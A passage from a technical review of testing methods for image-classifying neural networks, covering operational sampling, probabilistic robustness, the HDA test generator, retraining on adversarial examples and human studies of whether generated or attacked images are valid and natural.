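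Labelling the test data is usually the main expense. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a hospital that wants to know how well a model it bought reads scans of its own patients. The hospital can easily collect scans, but it may need a biopsy to find out whether a growth is malignant.

Li and colleagues therefore use a small sample chosen to represent all the collected inputs. Their program divides the output range of each neuron in the last hidden layer into 20 sections and measures what share of the inputs falls into each. It then builds up the sample in steps. At each step, it draws 300 random groups of five inputs and adds the group that brings the sample's shares closest to those of the full set. This method needed about half as many labels as random sampling to reach the same precision.

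The procedure resembles k-multisection coverage. Li and colleagues show that if every combination of sections were equally common in use, matching the shares would amount to maximising coverage. A tester who maximises coverage in effect assumes that users use every part of the network's behaviour equally often.

They also tried sampling by the model's confidence, labelling more of the images on which confidence was low. For well-trained digit classifiers, the variance of the accuracy estimate was 20% to 38% of the variance under random sampling. But when they trained the classifiers on data with two labels swapped, such as 8 and 0, the variance was about three to four times as high as under random sampling, because the confidence of a model that is badly wrong in its new setting is also unreliable.

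Operational testing and the search for errors are compatible if the tester keeps track of the probabilities. Suppose that 10,000 collected images contain 95 errors, and that 80 of these fall among the 500 images on which the model is least confident. A random sample of 200 contains 1.9 errors on average. A sample of 100 from the 500 doubtful images and 100 from the other 9,500 contains about 16. This sample is unrepresentative, but the tester knows by how much and can correct for it:

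$$0.05\times 16\% + 0.95\times 0.16\% = 0.95\%$$

This is the true error rate. The corrected estimate is right on average but imprecise in any one sample, because a single error among the 9,500 confident images would almost double it.

DeepEST, the program of Guerriero and colleagues, applies this idea adaptively. About four times out of five, it favours images with low confidence or high surprise adequacy, which suggest an error. Otherwise it draws at random, so that it can also find errors these signals miss. With 200 labels, the version based on confidence found 44.6 of the 95 errors on MNIST. For one CIFAR-10 classifier it found 85 errors, compared with 12.6 for random sampling, but the mean squared error of its accuracy estimate was about seven times as high. A version that combined confidence with surprise found 25 errors for that classifier, with about twice the squared error of random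 sampling. On MNIST, the combined version estimated accuracy much more precisely than random sampling. The loss of precision that comes with finding more errors seems to depend heavily on the model and the data.

DeepEST can only choose from an existing collection of images, and no sampling scheme can reveal a fault that none of those images triggers. Confirming that a system is very reliable also requires an enormous collection. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than one input in a million, a tester needs about three million random inputs with no errors.

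### Probabilistic robustness

To get beyond the collected images, a tester can generate variants of each one and ask what share of them the model gets right. This share is the seed's probabilistic robustness:

$$PR(x,\gamma)=\Pr\big(f(x')=f(x)\big),\qquad x'\sim p(\cdot\mid x),\ \|x'-x\|\le\gamma$$

The distribution $p(\cdot\mid x)$ specifies how likely each variant of the seed $x$ is, and $\gamma$ is the radius of the ball. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025), a guide by the 2021 plan's lead author, contrasts this measure with the usual worst-case questions, such as whether the ball contains any adversarial example. Zhao considers the worst case relevant to security and the probabilistic measure more practical where nobody is attacking.

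Suppose one seed for testing a road-sign classifier represents clear signs by day, which make up 30% of its inputs, and another represents signs at dusk, which make up 1%. PGD finds an adversarial example near each seed, so both fail a worst-case test. But the model misclassifies only one in a million variants of the daytime seed, compared with 2% of the variants of the dusk seed. The daytime signs contribute 0.00003 percentage points to the overall failure rate, and the signs at dusk contribute 0.02, nearly 700 times as much. Averaging probabilistic robustness over all seeds, weighted by the share of inputs each represents, gives a use-weighted measure for the whole model. If the labels of the seeds and their variants are correct, this measure equals one minus the failure rate $\lambda$.

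The result depends on the distribution of variants as much as on the model. Suppose a model misclassifies a seed photograph with 3,072 pixel values only if the average brightness rises by more than 0.02, and the tester draws variants from an $L_\infty$ ball of radius 0.03 around that photograph. If the tester changes each value independently by a random amount between −0.03 and 0.03, the changes almost cancel. A rise of 0.02 in the average would be 64 standard deviations, so the measured robustness is 100%. If the tester instead brightens or darkens the whole photograph by a single random amount in the same range, one variant in six causes an error, and the measured robustness is 83%.

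Most research uses independent noise or something close to it. Of the 15 estimators in Zhao's table, 12 use random noise within a norm ball, two use changes such as rotation, and one alters characters in text prompts. A high score from a noise-based estimator is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle changes in lighting or fog.

*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for testers who do not know the distribution of variants. If a tester allows every distribution within the ball and the ball contains an adversarial example, one of those distributions puts all its probability on that example, so the estimate is zero. A conservative estimate can therefore differ from the worst case only if it rules out some distributions.

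When errors are rare, estimating how often they occur takes many runs of the model, even if the distribution is known. Several of the methods that Zhao describes reduce this number with multi-level splitting, which treats one rare event as a series of more common ones. The program draws, say, 1,000 noisy variants and keeps the half that come closest to an error. It makes new variants from these through small random changes, accepting only changes that leave a variant at least as close to an error as the furthest one it kept, and then again keeps the closest half. If it takes 20 halvings to reach the errors, their share is about $0.5^{20}$, or one in a million. The program has then run the model some tens of thousands of times, instead of the several million that simple random sampling would need.

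Researchers also want to train models for this measure. A method from 2022, reprinted in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), requires models to handle most variants of an input instead of all of them, to avoid the loss of accuracy that comes with worst-case training. Zhao suggests changing the attack in adversarial training to look for the widest region of errors around a seed instead of the error with the highest loss. This would bring the attack closer to errors that occur by chance, but Zhao leaves an efficient algorithm to later work. The guide also notes that there is no common benchmark, though *PRBench* (2025) has since proposed one.

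### How HDA testing works

Huang and colleagues put much of the 2021 plan into practice with hierarchical distribution-aware (HDA) testing. It works at two levels, using a density over image features to choose where to search and a measure of image quality to guide the search among pixels.

To estimate the density, the encoder of a VAE turns each of the $n$ training images into a small bell curve in latent space, with centre $\mu_i$ and spread $\sigma_i$. The average of these curves is the estimated density at any latent vector $z$:

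$$\hat p(z)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal N(z;\mu_i,\sigma_i^2)$$

An image has a high density if many training images have similar features. The density is easier to estimate because the latent spaces are small, with 4 to 32 features. Huang and colleagues generated images from this density and from uniformly random latent vectors. The images from the density resembled the training data far more, with an FID of 0.4 against 13.7 on MNIST.

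The second step selects seeds that are both common and vulnerable. Measuring the probabilistic robustness of every candidate would use up the testing budget, so Huang and colleagues predict it. They compare the model's output for a candidate with its outputs for images of other classes. If one of those outputs is very close, a small change to the candidate may change its label. On five datasets, this indicator's correlation with measured robustness was between 0.56 and 0.79. The program scales density and vulnerability to the same range, multiplies them, and selects the candidates with the highest products.

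The product of density and vulnerability score only roughly approximates each region's contribution to the failure rate. A candidate with twice the density and half the vulnerability score of another gets the same rank, but the true proportions of errors in the two balls can differ by a factor of thousands, in which case the ranking gives density too much weight.

The third step is a genetic search around each seed. Like GenAttack, it starts with noisy copies of the seed (1,000 of them) and needs only black-box access, but it uses two fitness functions:

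$$F_1=\max_{i\neq y}f_i(x')-f_y(x'),\qquad F_2=F_1+\alpha\,Q(x,x')$$

Here $f_i$ is the model's output for label $i$, $y$ is the true label, $Q$ is a score for image quality, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. In the main experiments, a lower MSE gives a higher $Q$. While the model still labels most of the population correctly, the program selects parents by $F_1$, which favours images closer to being misclassified. Once most are misclassified, it switches to $F_2$, which also favours images close to the seed. If the model then labels most of them correctly again, the program returns to $F_1$.

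Alternating between the two functions keeps the search from losing its adversarial examples. When Huang and colleagues used only $F_2$ and raised $\alpha$, the search optimized images that the model classified correctly, and the share of adversarial examples in the population dropped to zero. With both functions, the share stayed around 60%.

### The effect of the search and the effect of the seeds

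Huang and colleagues trained ten models on each of five datasets and ran several methods on 100 seeds per model. Their coverage-guided baseline adds random noise to raise neuron coverage. They tried each method with random seeds and with seeds selected by HDA's ranking, which makes it possible to separate the two parts of the method. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

| Search | Seeds | Seeds that led to an error | FID | Time in seconds |
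|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | random | 100% | 96.1 | 9.3 |
| PGD | selected | 100% | 98.6 | 9.7 |
| Coverage-guided | random | 15% | 87.9 | 6,678 |
| Coverage-guided | selected | 45% | 90.5 | 1,823 |
| HDA | random | 100% | 62.6 | 352 |
| HDA | selected | 100% | 65.8 | 709 |

With the same selected seeds, PGD and HDA both succeeded every time. HDA's images had a lower FID, 65.8 against 98.6 for PGD, but HDA took about 73 times as long. The gap in FID is nearly the same with random seeds, so it comes from HDA's genetic search rather than the choice of seeds.

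The lower FID compared with PGD is also largely a result of the search objective. FID here compares the adversarial examples with their seeds, and $F_2$ rewards images with a small squared difference from the seed. PGD can use the whole radius and gains nothing by making a smaller change.

Huang and colleagues did not include the Carlini-Wagner attack, which would have been a fairer comparison because its objective has nearly the same form as HDA's second fitness function with MSE as the quality score. They did run AutoAttack, which has one component that minimises the size of the change. On adversarially trained digit classifiers, AutoAttack's FID was 0.035 and HDA's was 0.029, a difference that was not statistically significant. HDA still did clearly better on the other four datasets.

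HDA's advantage in density comes from its choice of seeds. On MNIST, the selected seeds had about nine times the density of random ones (0.0293 against 0.0034, on a scale normalised to the training data), and HDA's adversarial examples had almost the same density as their seeds (0.0292). Changing an image by a few brightness steps hardly moves it in latent space, so PGD would have produced examples of about the same density from the same seeds.

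Seed selection also explains HDA's apparent strength against robust models. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, HDA found errors from 86.5% of its seeds, compared with 45.5% for PGD and 41.9% for AutoAttack. But in this experiment HDA started from selected seeds, while the attacks started from random ones. When both HDA and PGD started from random seeds, on ordinary MNIST classifiers, PGD succeeded on 42% and HDA on 21%. The data may also contain a mistake, because FGSM and PGD have identical results, down to the last digit of the standard deviations, in two of the ten combinations of dataset and training method.

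The best evidence for selecting seeds this way is a measurement the paper barely discusses. Huang and colleagues used multi-level splitting to estimate what share of random noise within the ball causes an error, and they report the average logarithm of this share. If these are natural logarithms, noise fools the model about once in a million tries around a typical random CIFAR-10 seed, although PGD succeeds from every one of these seeds, and about 8% of the time around a typical selected seed. This difference is useful because the tester now has a list of common-looking images on which ordinary noise may well cause failures. It also explains why the coverage-guided method, which only adds noise, succeeded three times as often with selected seeds.

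For MNIST, the same calculation implies that noise causes an error only about once in four billion tries, even around selected seeds (and less often if the logarithms are to base 10). HDA still found an adversarial example near 68% of these seeds. Judged by operational likelihood, most of these examples are negligible unless something other than random noise produces them.

### Comparison with filters and latent search

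Huang and colleagues also compared HDA with two methods that use a generative model. One, by Dola and colleagues, is a search with an outlier filter, and the other decodes random latent vectors. On MNIST, 22.5% of the examples from the filtered search were valid, compared with 98.5% from the random latent vectors and 99.3% from HDA. On SVHN, the figures were 11.3%, 100% and 100%.

"Valid" means that the image passed the reconstruction threshold of Dola and colleagues. Nobody asked people whether they could recognise the images. A VAE reconstructs its own outputs well, so images from the latent search were almost certain to pass, and HDA's images pass too because they differ so little from ordinary test images. The filter method's low score mainly reflects wasted effort, because a tester who uses it would discard the images that fail.

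The distances from the seed are better evidence of whether the errors are real. On MNIST, the average distance was 0.076 for HDA, 0.558 for the latent search and 0.917 for the filter method. In one of the paper's images, the latent search turned a 7 into what looks like a 1. HDA avoids this problem by staying within the ball around the seed.

HDA's guarantee is also more reliable in practice than in theory. A search that uses the whole of $r$ can change a digit's true label, but the experiments used a radius of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10, far below the measured values of $r$. HDA's examples therefore very probably keep their labels, which can be said of few methods that search a latent space.

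### Retraining on the results

The purpose of finding these errors is to repair them. Huang and colleagues drew 10,000 images from the estimated density and used each method to find adversarial examples around them. They then trained the models for ten more epochs with 500, 5,000 or 50,000 of these examples added to the training data. They measured the effect on a separate set of adversarial examples, all of which the original models got wrong. The table shows the results with 50,000 examples.

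| Added examples | MNIST test accuracy | MNIST errors repaired | SVHN test accuracy | SVHN errors repaired | Break-even share on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 0% | 94.9% | 0% | – |
| PGD | 96.9% | 90.5% | 63.8% | 70.1% | 31% |
| Coverage-guided | 98.4% | 71.1% | 76.4% | 56.6% | 25% |
| Outlier filter | 97.1% | 51.1% | 72.2% | 18.2% | 55% |
| Latent search | 97.1% | 55.4% | 78.2% | 24.0% | 41% |
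| HDA | 98.2% | 99.1% | 80.6% | 91.3% | 14% |

HDA repaired the most errors on both datasets. It also preserved the most accuracy on SVHN, but test accuracy on these ordinary house numbers still fell from 94.9% to 80.6%, which almost quadrupled the model's error rate.

The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the share of inputs in use that would have to be adversarial examples like those in the test before retraining reduced total errors. For HDA the share is about 14%. A house-number reader is unlikely to receive that many in ordinary use, so the retrained model would be less reliable than the original.

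Training on fewer examples does less harm. With 500 examples, HDA reduced accuracy on SVHN by one percentage point and repaired 51% of the errors, for a break-even share of about 2%. On MNIST, the share is only 0.5% even with 50,000 examples. These trade-offs are better, but the probability estimates for noise suggest that the true share of such inputs is lower still. Part of the lost accuracy may also come from the extra training itself. A control that continued training on ordinary images alone would have shown whether it does.

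The comparison between methods also favours HDA. Huang and colleagues searched for the test examples using the same local measure of image quality as HDA, so HDA's model was retrained on the kind of error that appears in the test. They also did not run a new attack on the retrained models. A score of 91.3% means that the model now avoids most of a fixed list of old errors, but a new search might find others nearby.

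Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller loss of accuracy to HDA's examples being just beyond the model's decision boundary, where they need only small corrections. In *RobOT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues instead prefer to retrain on the test cases with the highest loss around a seed, because adversarial training works by reducing the loss on the strongest examples. Their method increased accuracy under attack by 67%, about 51% more than DeepGini, which prioritises inputs whose classification is uncertain.

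The disagreement is mostly about what to measure. Wang and colleagues test their models with FGSM and PGD, and a model that must withstand such attacks should be trained on the worst inputs. A tester concerned with accidents has no special reason to prioritise the examples with the highest loss, or mild ones that only an optimiser can find. Such a tester might do better to add randomly perturbed copies of common, fragile seeds to the training data. Zhao's guide cites a 2021 study in which training on random perturbations significantly improved probabilistic robustness, and the improvement carried over to test images.

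### What the estimated density represents

HDA relies on its latent space to identify which images are common. Huang and colleagues checked this by grouping the latent vectors into clusters and comparing the clusters with the true classes. They used the V-measure, the harmonic mean of two scores for this match, which is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for none. It was 0.565 for MNIST, 0.105 for CIFAR-10 and only 0.015 for SVHN. The SVHN figure is slightly wrong, because the harmonic mean of its two scores, 0.013 and 0.011, is about 0.012.

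The four latent features for SVHN thus contain almost no information about which digit an image shows. They probably describe its colours and brightness. A density over these features can still be useful, because lighting is also part of the operational profile. But if one digit is rare on the houses in question, the density will not reflect that, and images may rank as common inputs only because their backgrounds are common.

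Taking the candidates with the highest products creates another bias. Suppose that 5% of a system's inputs are nearly identical, and so form a sharp peak in the density, while the other 95% are more varied. Ranking by density fills the list with seeds from the peak, and the other 95% may never be tested. Handwritten 1s, which vary little, may well have this effect in MNIST. Operational testing avoids the problem by drawing inputs in proportion to how often they occur, and a tester could do the same with HDA by using weighted random sampling to choose seeds.

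Learned features can also miss the property that makes an image unusual. In *Models of Computational Profiles to Study the Likelihood of DNN Metamorphic Test Cases*, Merlo, Marhaba and colleagues (2021) rotated pictures of clothing until a classifier mislabelled them. They estimated how likely each picture's neuron activations were, given the training images of the class the model chose. For seven of the ten classes, the likelihoods of the rotated pictures overlapped with those of ordinary ones, while those of random-pixel images mostly did not. The training pictures show clothes upright, so a boot at a steep angle is rare in these data even if its activations are typical. Merlo and colleagues used activations instead of a VAE, but any density over compressed features can fail in the same way.

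### When the profile changes

Zhao and colleagues expect the operational profile to differ from the existing data and to change after release, and they suggest using simulation and data augmentation to learn it. Huang and colleagues assume that the training data match future inputs and leave changes in the distribution to later work. HDA's experiments therefore support claims about benchmark data, and whether they apply to real use depends on this assumption.

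Operational testing handles change better because it needs only a supply of recent inputs, not a model of the profile. Li and colleagues simulated several changes of setting. Reducing the resolution of ImageNet photographs lowered one classifier's accuracy from 75.9% to 68.8%, and blocking parts of the picture lowered a steering network's score from 91.8% to 83.5%. Their sampling method saved at least as many labels under these conditions as on the original data. Testers most need that efficiency when conditions change, but the changes here, including dirt and darkness, were simulated rather than recorded on real roads.

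HDA could also estimate its density from pictures taken in the field instead of training images, since unlabelled pictures are enough to train a VAE and fit the curves. The tester would then need labels only for the selected seeds. The density would reflect a sample of actual use, but it would still miss conditions absent from that sample, such as snow if the pictures were all taken in July.

A tester can update the overall failure rate without new tests when known conditions become more or less common. The road-sign classifier described earlier gets 1% of clear images and 20% of foggy ones wrong. If 2% of the images are foggy, its overall error rate is 1.4%. If the operator opens a coastal route and the share of foggy images rises to 10%, the error rate becomes 2.9%, although the model has not changed. A tester who has kept the two error rates separate can calculate the new overall rate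 using only the weather records for the new route.

Turning such figures into a claim about a vehicle takes further work. Zhao's guide notes that safety is a property of the whole system, including its backup sensors and human oversight, and that a classifier error matters only if it leads to a system failure. An analysis of how classifier errors lead to such failures should determine the radius, the distribution of variants and the definition of an error. Zhao lists a complete case study, from the norm ball to the finished system, as work still to be done.

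## How people judge the generated tests

Only people can decide whether a generated image is valid and still has its intended label. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked 220 paid online workers to judge the output of five tools. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, the GAN-based tool of Dunn and colleagues, search inside a generative model. DeepJanus redraws digits from control points.

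Each tool produced 100 handwritten digits and 100 house numbers that a classifier got wrong. Each tool except DeepJanus, which had no workable way to represent photographs, also produced 20 ImageNet pictures. To save computing time, every digit was meant to be a 5 and every ImageNet picture a pizza. Two people looked at each image and either chose a class or answered that it fit none of them. Each survey also included one image with an obvious answer, to catch careless responses.

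An image counted as valid if both people chose a class. Riccio and Tonella left out images when the two disagreed about validity. In the table, "label kept" is the share of valid images that still showed a 5 or a pizza.

| Tool | MNIST: valid | MNIST: label kept | SVHN: valid | SVHN: label kept | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
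| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

The two judges disagreed about the validity of 24% to 32% of each tool's house-number images, so the SVHN percentages cover only the images they agreed on. The results are worse when all the images are counted. People confirmed 362 of the 500 reported errors on MNIST and 61 of the 80 on ImageNet, but only 114 of the 500 on SVHN. Of those 114, DeepXplore found 41, DLFuzz 35, Feature Perturbations 28, Sinvad 6 and DeepJanus 4.

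### Why small pixel changes did well

People judged at least 96% of DLFuzz's images valid on every dataset, even though it uses no information about what digits look like. It changes a real image so little that the shapes stay in place and the result is about as recognisable as the original. DeepXplore does not limit the total change, and its lighting rule turned some digits almost completely white or black. Riccio and Tonella recommend limiting the distance from the seed image, which would have prevented this.

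Sinvad draws a new image each time, so it can produce a valid image of the wrong thing. People judged 90% of its house-number images valid, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. As with the 7 that became a 1, a filter for unusual images can't catch this mistake.

Searching for errors makes the problem worse, because a good classifier changes its answer when the digit changes. Suppose a generator alters 1,000 digits and turns 100 of them into other digits. A model that mislabels 1% of images makes 9 real errors on the 900 digits that kept their label. The tool also reports the model's 99 correct answers on the changed digits as errors, so only 8% of the reported errors are real. If the model mislabels 10%, it makes 90 real errors and the tool wrongly reports 90 correct answers, so half the reported errors are real. Riccio and Tonella found a related effect in their earlier work on DeepJanus,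 where misclassified images were more likely to be invalid if the tested model was good.

It therefore matters which images the judges see. *DILLEMA* (2025) describes a tool that edits existing images with language models and a diffusion model. Workers found that only 1 of 300 edited images no longer matched its original label. The 300 were a random sample of all the edited images, including those that the model classified correctly, so the result isn't comparable with the table's percentages for misclassified images. It is still a good result, because one changed label in 300 will account for few of the reported errors unless the tested model is extremely accurate.

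DLFuzz's weak result on SVHN is harder to explain, because its changes are small and yet only half of its valid house numbers still looked like a 5. House numbers in SVHN are blurry and often include parts of neighbouring digits, so people may have misread some of the originals too. Riccio and Tonella report no results for unaltered house numbers, which would have shown how much of the loss the tools caused. But blur can't account for all of Sinvad's loss, since DLFuzz's images kept their label more than five times as often on the same dataset.

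DeepJanus did well on MNIST, where pen strokes describe a digit almost completely. On SVHN, it reduced coloured photographs to black-and-white outlines, and people recognised a house number in only 61% of the images they agreed on.

On ImageNet, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations both used a BigGAN generator, but people judged their images differently. They agreed on whether an image was valid for only 10 of Sinvad's 20 images, and judged 6 of those 10 valid. They judged all 20 images from Feature Perturbations valid, and all 20 still showed a pizza. Riccio and Tonella suggest this is because Feature Perturbations keeps the generator's internal values within the range seen in training, while Sinvad doesn't. This is plausible, but such a limit isn't always enough. Maryam and colleagues also limited a BigGAN's latent values to their usual range, and people confirmed fewer than half of its pizza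 errors. However, their search changed the latent vector itself, while Feature Perturbations changes the output of the generator's first layers. Their judges could also choose among more wrong classes.

Riccio and Tonella propose combining the two approaches. A generative model would supply new images, a validator would remove the invalid ones, and a tool like DLFuzz would then make small changes to the rest. This would probably give more valid tests that also differ from the existing data. But the errors would again depend on computed noise, which Riccio and Tonella consider hard to observe in the real world unless a camera malfunctions.

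### Automated validators compared with people

Paying two people to look at every test is expensive, so Riccio and Tonella checked whether programs could replace them. They applied DAIV (the filter by Dola and colleagues) and SelfOracle to the same images. Both programs reject images that a VAE reconstructs poorly. The table gives each program's average agreement with people across the test generation tools. The last row, calculated from the published counts, gives the agreement for a rule that accepts every image.

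| Validator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIV | 67% | 70% | 87% |
| SelfOracle | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| Accept every image | 96% | 81% | 87% |

Riccio and Tonella describe the overall average of 78% as a good match, but accepting every image would have scored at least as well as either program on every dataset, because most of the images were valid. SelfOracle's higher scores on MNIST and SVHN also came from accepting more images.

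The two validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, missed most of the images that people judged invalid. Both accepted all 19 of the MNIST images that people rejected. Of the 70 invalid SVHN house numbers, DAIV caught 40 and SelfOracle caught 29. DeepJanus generated 30 of the 40 that DAIV caught and all 29 that SelfOracle caught. Both programs rejected almost all of DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers, including the 46 that people could read.

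People accepted 75 of DeepXplore's digit images and rejected 18, and DAIV and SelfOracle almost reversed these judgements. DAIV accepted all 18 of the images people had rejected and rejected 65 of the 75 valid ones, and SelfOracle's results were nearly the same. They rejected valid digits mainly because many had a slightly grey background, which a VAE trained on MNIST reconstructs poorly. An almost black image with no visible digit is probably easy to reconstruct. DAIV also rejected 59 of DLFuzz's 99 valid digits, apparently because of faint noise in the background.

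On ImageNet, both programs accepted every image. The training photographs are so varied that the VAE learned to rebuild almost any texture or edge, so it could also rebuild the incoherent patchworks that Sinvad sometimes produced. It could rebuild many of the celebrity portraits that Riccio and Tonella used as examples of invalid input, so DAIV had no usable threshold.

Across all of DeepXplore's digit images, the automated validator DAIV rejected 65% and people rejected 19%. Rejection rates from automated validators, such as the 42% that Dola and colleagues reported, are therefore a poor guide to human judgement. Maryam and colleagues, including Riccio, left automated validators out of their later benchmark and relied on people.

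Another option is to let a program learn from human judgements. Riccio and Tonella suggest adding information from people to validators and training them on slightly noisy images. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) takes such a human-in-the-loop approach and evaluates it on images derived from CIFAR-10 and on an industrial dataset that two independent people labelled. Learning from human judgements is more promising than using a reconstruction score alone, because the program can learn that people ignore a grey background.

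### A comparison that used LPIPS instead of judges

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, by Mzoughi and colleagues, compared DeepHunter, Sinvad, DeepFault and AdvGAN without human judges. DeepFault identifies neurons linked to wrong answers and alters the image to activate them. AdvGAN trains a network to produce an adversarial change in a single pass. The study measures naturalness with LPIPS, the learned measure of how different an image looks from its seed, where a lower value means a closer match.

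Each cell below gives the share of seeds for which the tool found an error, the average LPIPS and the time per image.

| Tool | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 71%, 0.45, 2 s | 72%, 0.23, 46 s | 34%, 0.22, 1,080 s |
| DeepFault | 1%, 0.17, 0.2 s | 90%, 0.61, 1 s | 43%, 0.44, 743 s |
| AdvGAN | 99%, 0.12, 16 s | 84%, 0.29, 25 s | 32%, 0.30, 60 s |
| Sinvad | 89%, 0.29, 58 s | 52%, 0.56, 87 s | 100%, 0.94, 540 s |

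Sinvad's perfect success rate on ImageNet is the least meaningful number in the table, because its VAE could not handle large photographs. It produced invalid images, some of them black, so the classifier failed to recognise the original object in them. Sinvad's LPIPS value, by far the worst of any tool, indicated the problem. In Riccio and Tonella's study, where Sinvad used BigGAN instead of a VAE, people accepted at least some of its photographs, so the result depends heavily on the generator.

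LPIPS is less useful for judging more ordinary images. DeepHunter had the worst LPIPS score on MNIST, although its tilted and blurred digits can look natural. Mzoughi and colleagues acknowledge that LPIPS is only a proxy and that other measures might contradict it.

They also report that tools that find more errors tend to produce less natural images, but the evidence is mixed. On MNIST, AdvGAN had both the highest success rate and the best LPIPS score, and on ImageNet the pattern depends largely on Sinvad's broken images.

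The efficiency figures are more useful. AdvGAN's time per image only quadrupled from MNIST to ImageNet, while DeepHunter's rose about 500-fold, to 18 minutes. DeepHunter also tries many changes for each seed, and only 2.3% of its altered ImageNet pictures caused an error. However, the times come from runs on only ten seeds. Sinvad's times also include training its VAE, so its time per image would fall in a larger test.

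### People looking for signs of alteration

Naturalness is a stricter standard than validity, since people may recognise a dog in a picture that has obviously been edited. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested the naturalness of images from six unrestricted attacks, which may change a picture by any amount as long as the result looks unmodified. Three of the attacks recolour photographs, and the other three (DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA) alter them with a diffusion model.

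Participants first had to pass a colour blindness test and pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered by one attack, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). After excluding people who failed attention checks, Fazlija and colleagues had complete ratings from 346 participants.

Fazlija and colleagues also chose a suitable statistical test, which required evidence that the average ratings of real and altered pictures differed by no more than 0.2 points. An ordinary test can find no significant difference just because the study is too small. None of the six attacks met the 0.2-point requirement.

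| Attack | Altered pictures | Real pictures | Gap | Attempts that fooled the model | Altered pictures flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv (colour) | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 14% | 89% |
| cAdv (colour) | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 31% | 90% |
| Natural Color Fool (colour) | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 92% | 95% |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 45% | 89% |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 8% | 29% |
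| ACA (diffusion) | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 43% | 61% |

Even AdvPP, the least visible attack, missed the limit by a factor of more than five. It also fooled the model least often, while Natural Color Fool succeeded most often and was the easiest to spot. Six attacks are too few to establish a general trade-off, but a high success rate does not mean that the pictures look natural.

The study's conditions made the alterations easier to notice. The target model had been adversarially trained, and the photographs were among those it classified most confidently, so an attack needed larger changes than it would against an ordinary model. The participants also knew to look for alterations, and someone scrolling past a single picture would probably notice fewer. The result is strong evidence against the claim that these attacks are imperceptible in general, but weaker evidence that they would attract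 attention in everyday use.

The ratings of real photographs also depended on which attack the participants saw. They averaged about 0.9 to 1.0 in four experiments but only 0.59 alongside AdvPP's images, although all six experiments took their real photographs from the same collection. Subtle alterations apparently made people suspicious of the real photographs too. A naturalness rating therefore means little without ratings of real images from the same session.

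Fazlija and colleagues also tested cheaper substitutes for human raters. Rating a full set of about 3,000 pictures with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, would cost about $5, compared with £215 for a human study of one attack. GPT-4o flagged most altered pictures from four attacks but missed 71% of those from AdvPP, the attack for which a tester would most need it.

Standard image metrics seemed to do even worse. The Fréchet distance, computed with a newer image network than the one in FID, ranked Natural Color Fool best and AdvPP worst, the reverse of the human ranking. Sample size may explain part of this reversal. The comparison used only successful attacks, about 2,700 pictures from Natural Color Fool but only about 240 from AdvPP, and the Fréchet distance tends to be higher for small samples. The kernel distance, whose usual estimate avoids this bias, ranked SemanticAdv and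 AdvPP best, the two that people also found hardest to spot.

The metrics also did poorly in a picture-by-picture comparison, which doesn't have this problem. Fazlija and colleagues correlated 15 metrics with the human ratings of individual pictures. Even the best metric, TOPIQ, rarely had a correlation above 0.3, and for three attacks it was near zero, so a tester who wants to know whether a particular picture looks natural still has to ask people.

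### Limits of judging single images

The average human rating of an image is more reliable when more people rate it. *RAISE* (2025), a study of real and AI-generated images that did not involve attacks, collected ratings from at least 23 people for each image, on a scale from 0 to 100. If individual ratings of an image have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is about 14 points for the average of two ratings and about 4 for the average of 23. Two judges per image are enough to compare tools over hundreds of images, but a tester relying on a single image needs more.

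The results also depend on what people are asked. Riccio and Tonella's workers had to choose a class or reject the image, and the study discarded cases where they disagreed about validity. Weissl and colleagues let people answer "Unsure" and reported the share of these answers separately from label preservation and a realism score. This works better for an image halfway between a 4 and a 9, because the result includes people's doubt. SCOOTER did not ask people to name the object. Some of ACA's pictures only vaguely resembled the originals, so a picture could look fairly real and still have lost its label.

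Riccio and Tonella's definition of validity refers to experts in the task. For digits, anyone who can read qualifies, but for a medical scan the expert is a radiologist. Crowd workers could say whether a scan looks smooth or blurry, but not whether an altered tumour still looks malignant.

Even experts can't tell from an image how often similar images will occur in use. People confirmed 98 of DLFuzz's 100 digits as real errors, more than for any other tool, but the noise in them may never occur outside a test. Estimating how often such images will occur requires records from the cameras and places where the system is used.

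Feasibility is just as hard to judge by eye. Natural Color Fool's odd colours would not matter to someone uploading pictures to a filter that no person supervises. DLFuzz adds only faint noise, but this is of little use to an attacker who can't edit the image file.

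## Attacks on physical objects and driving systems

An attacker who can't edit the image file has to alter a physical object in the camera's view, such as a road sign. The attacker chooses the colours on its surface, but the pixel values that reach the model also depend on the printer, the camera's distance and angle, the light, sensor noise and image compression.

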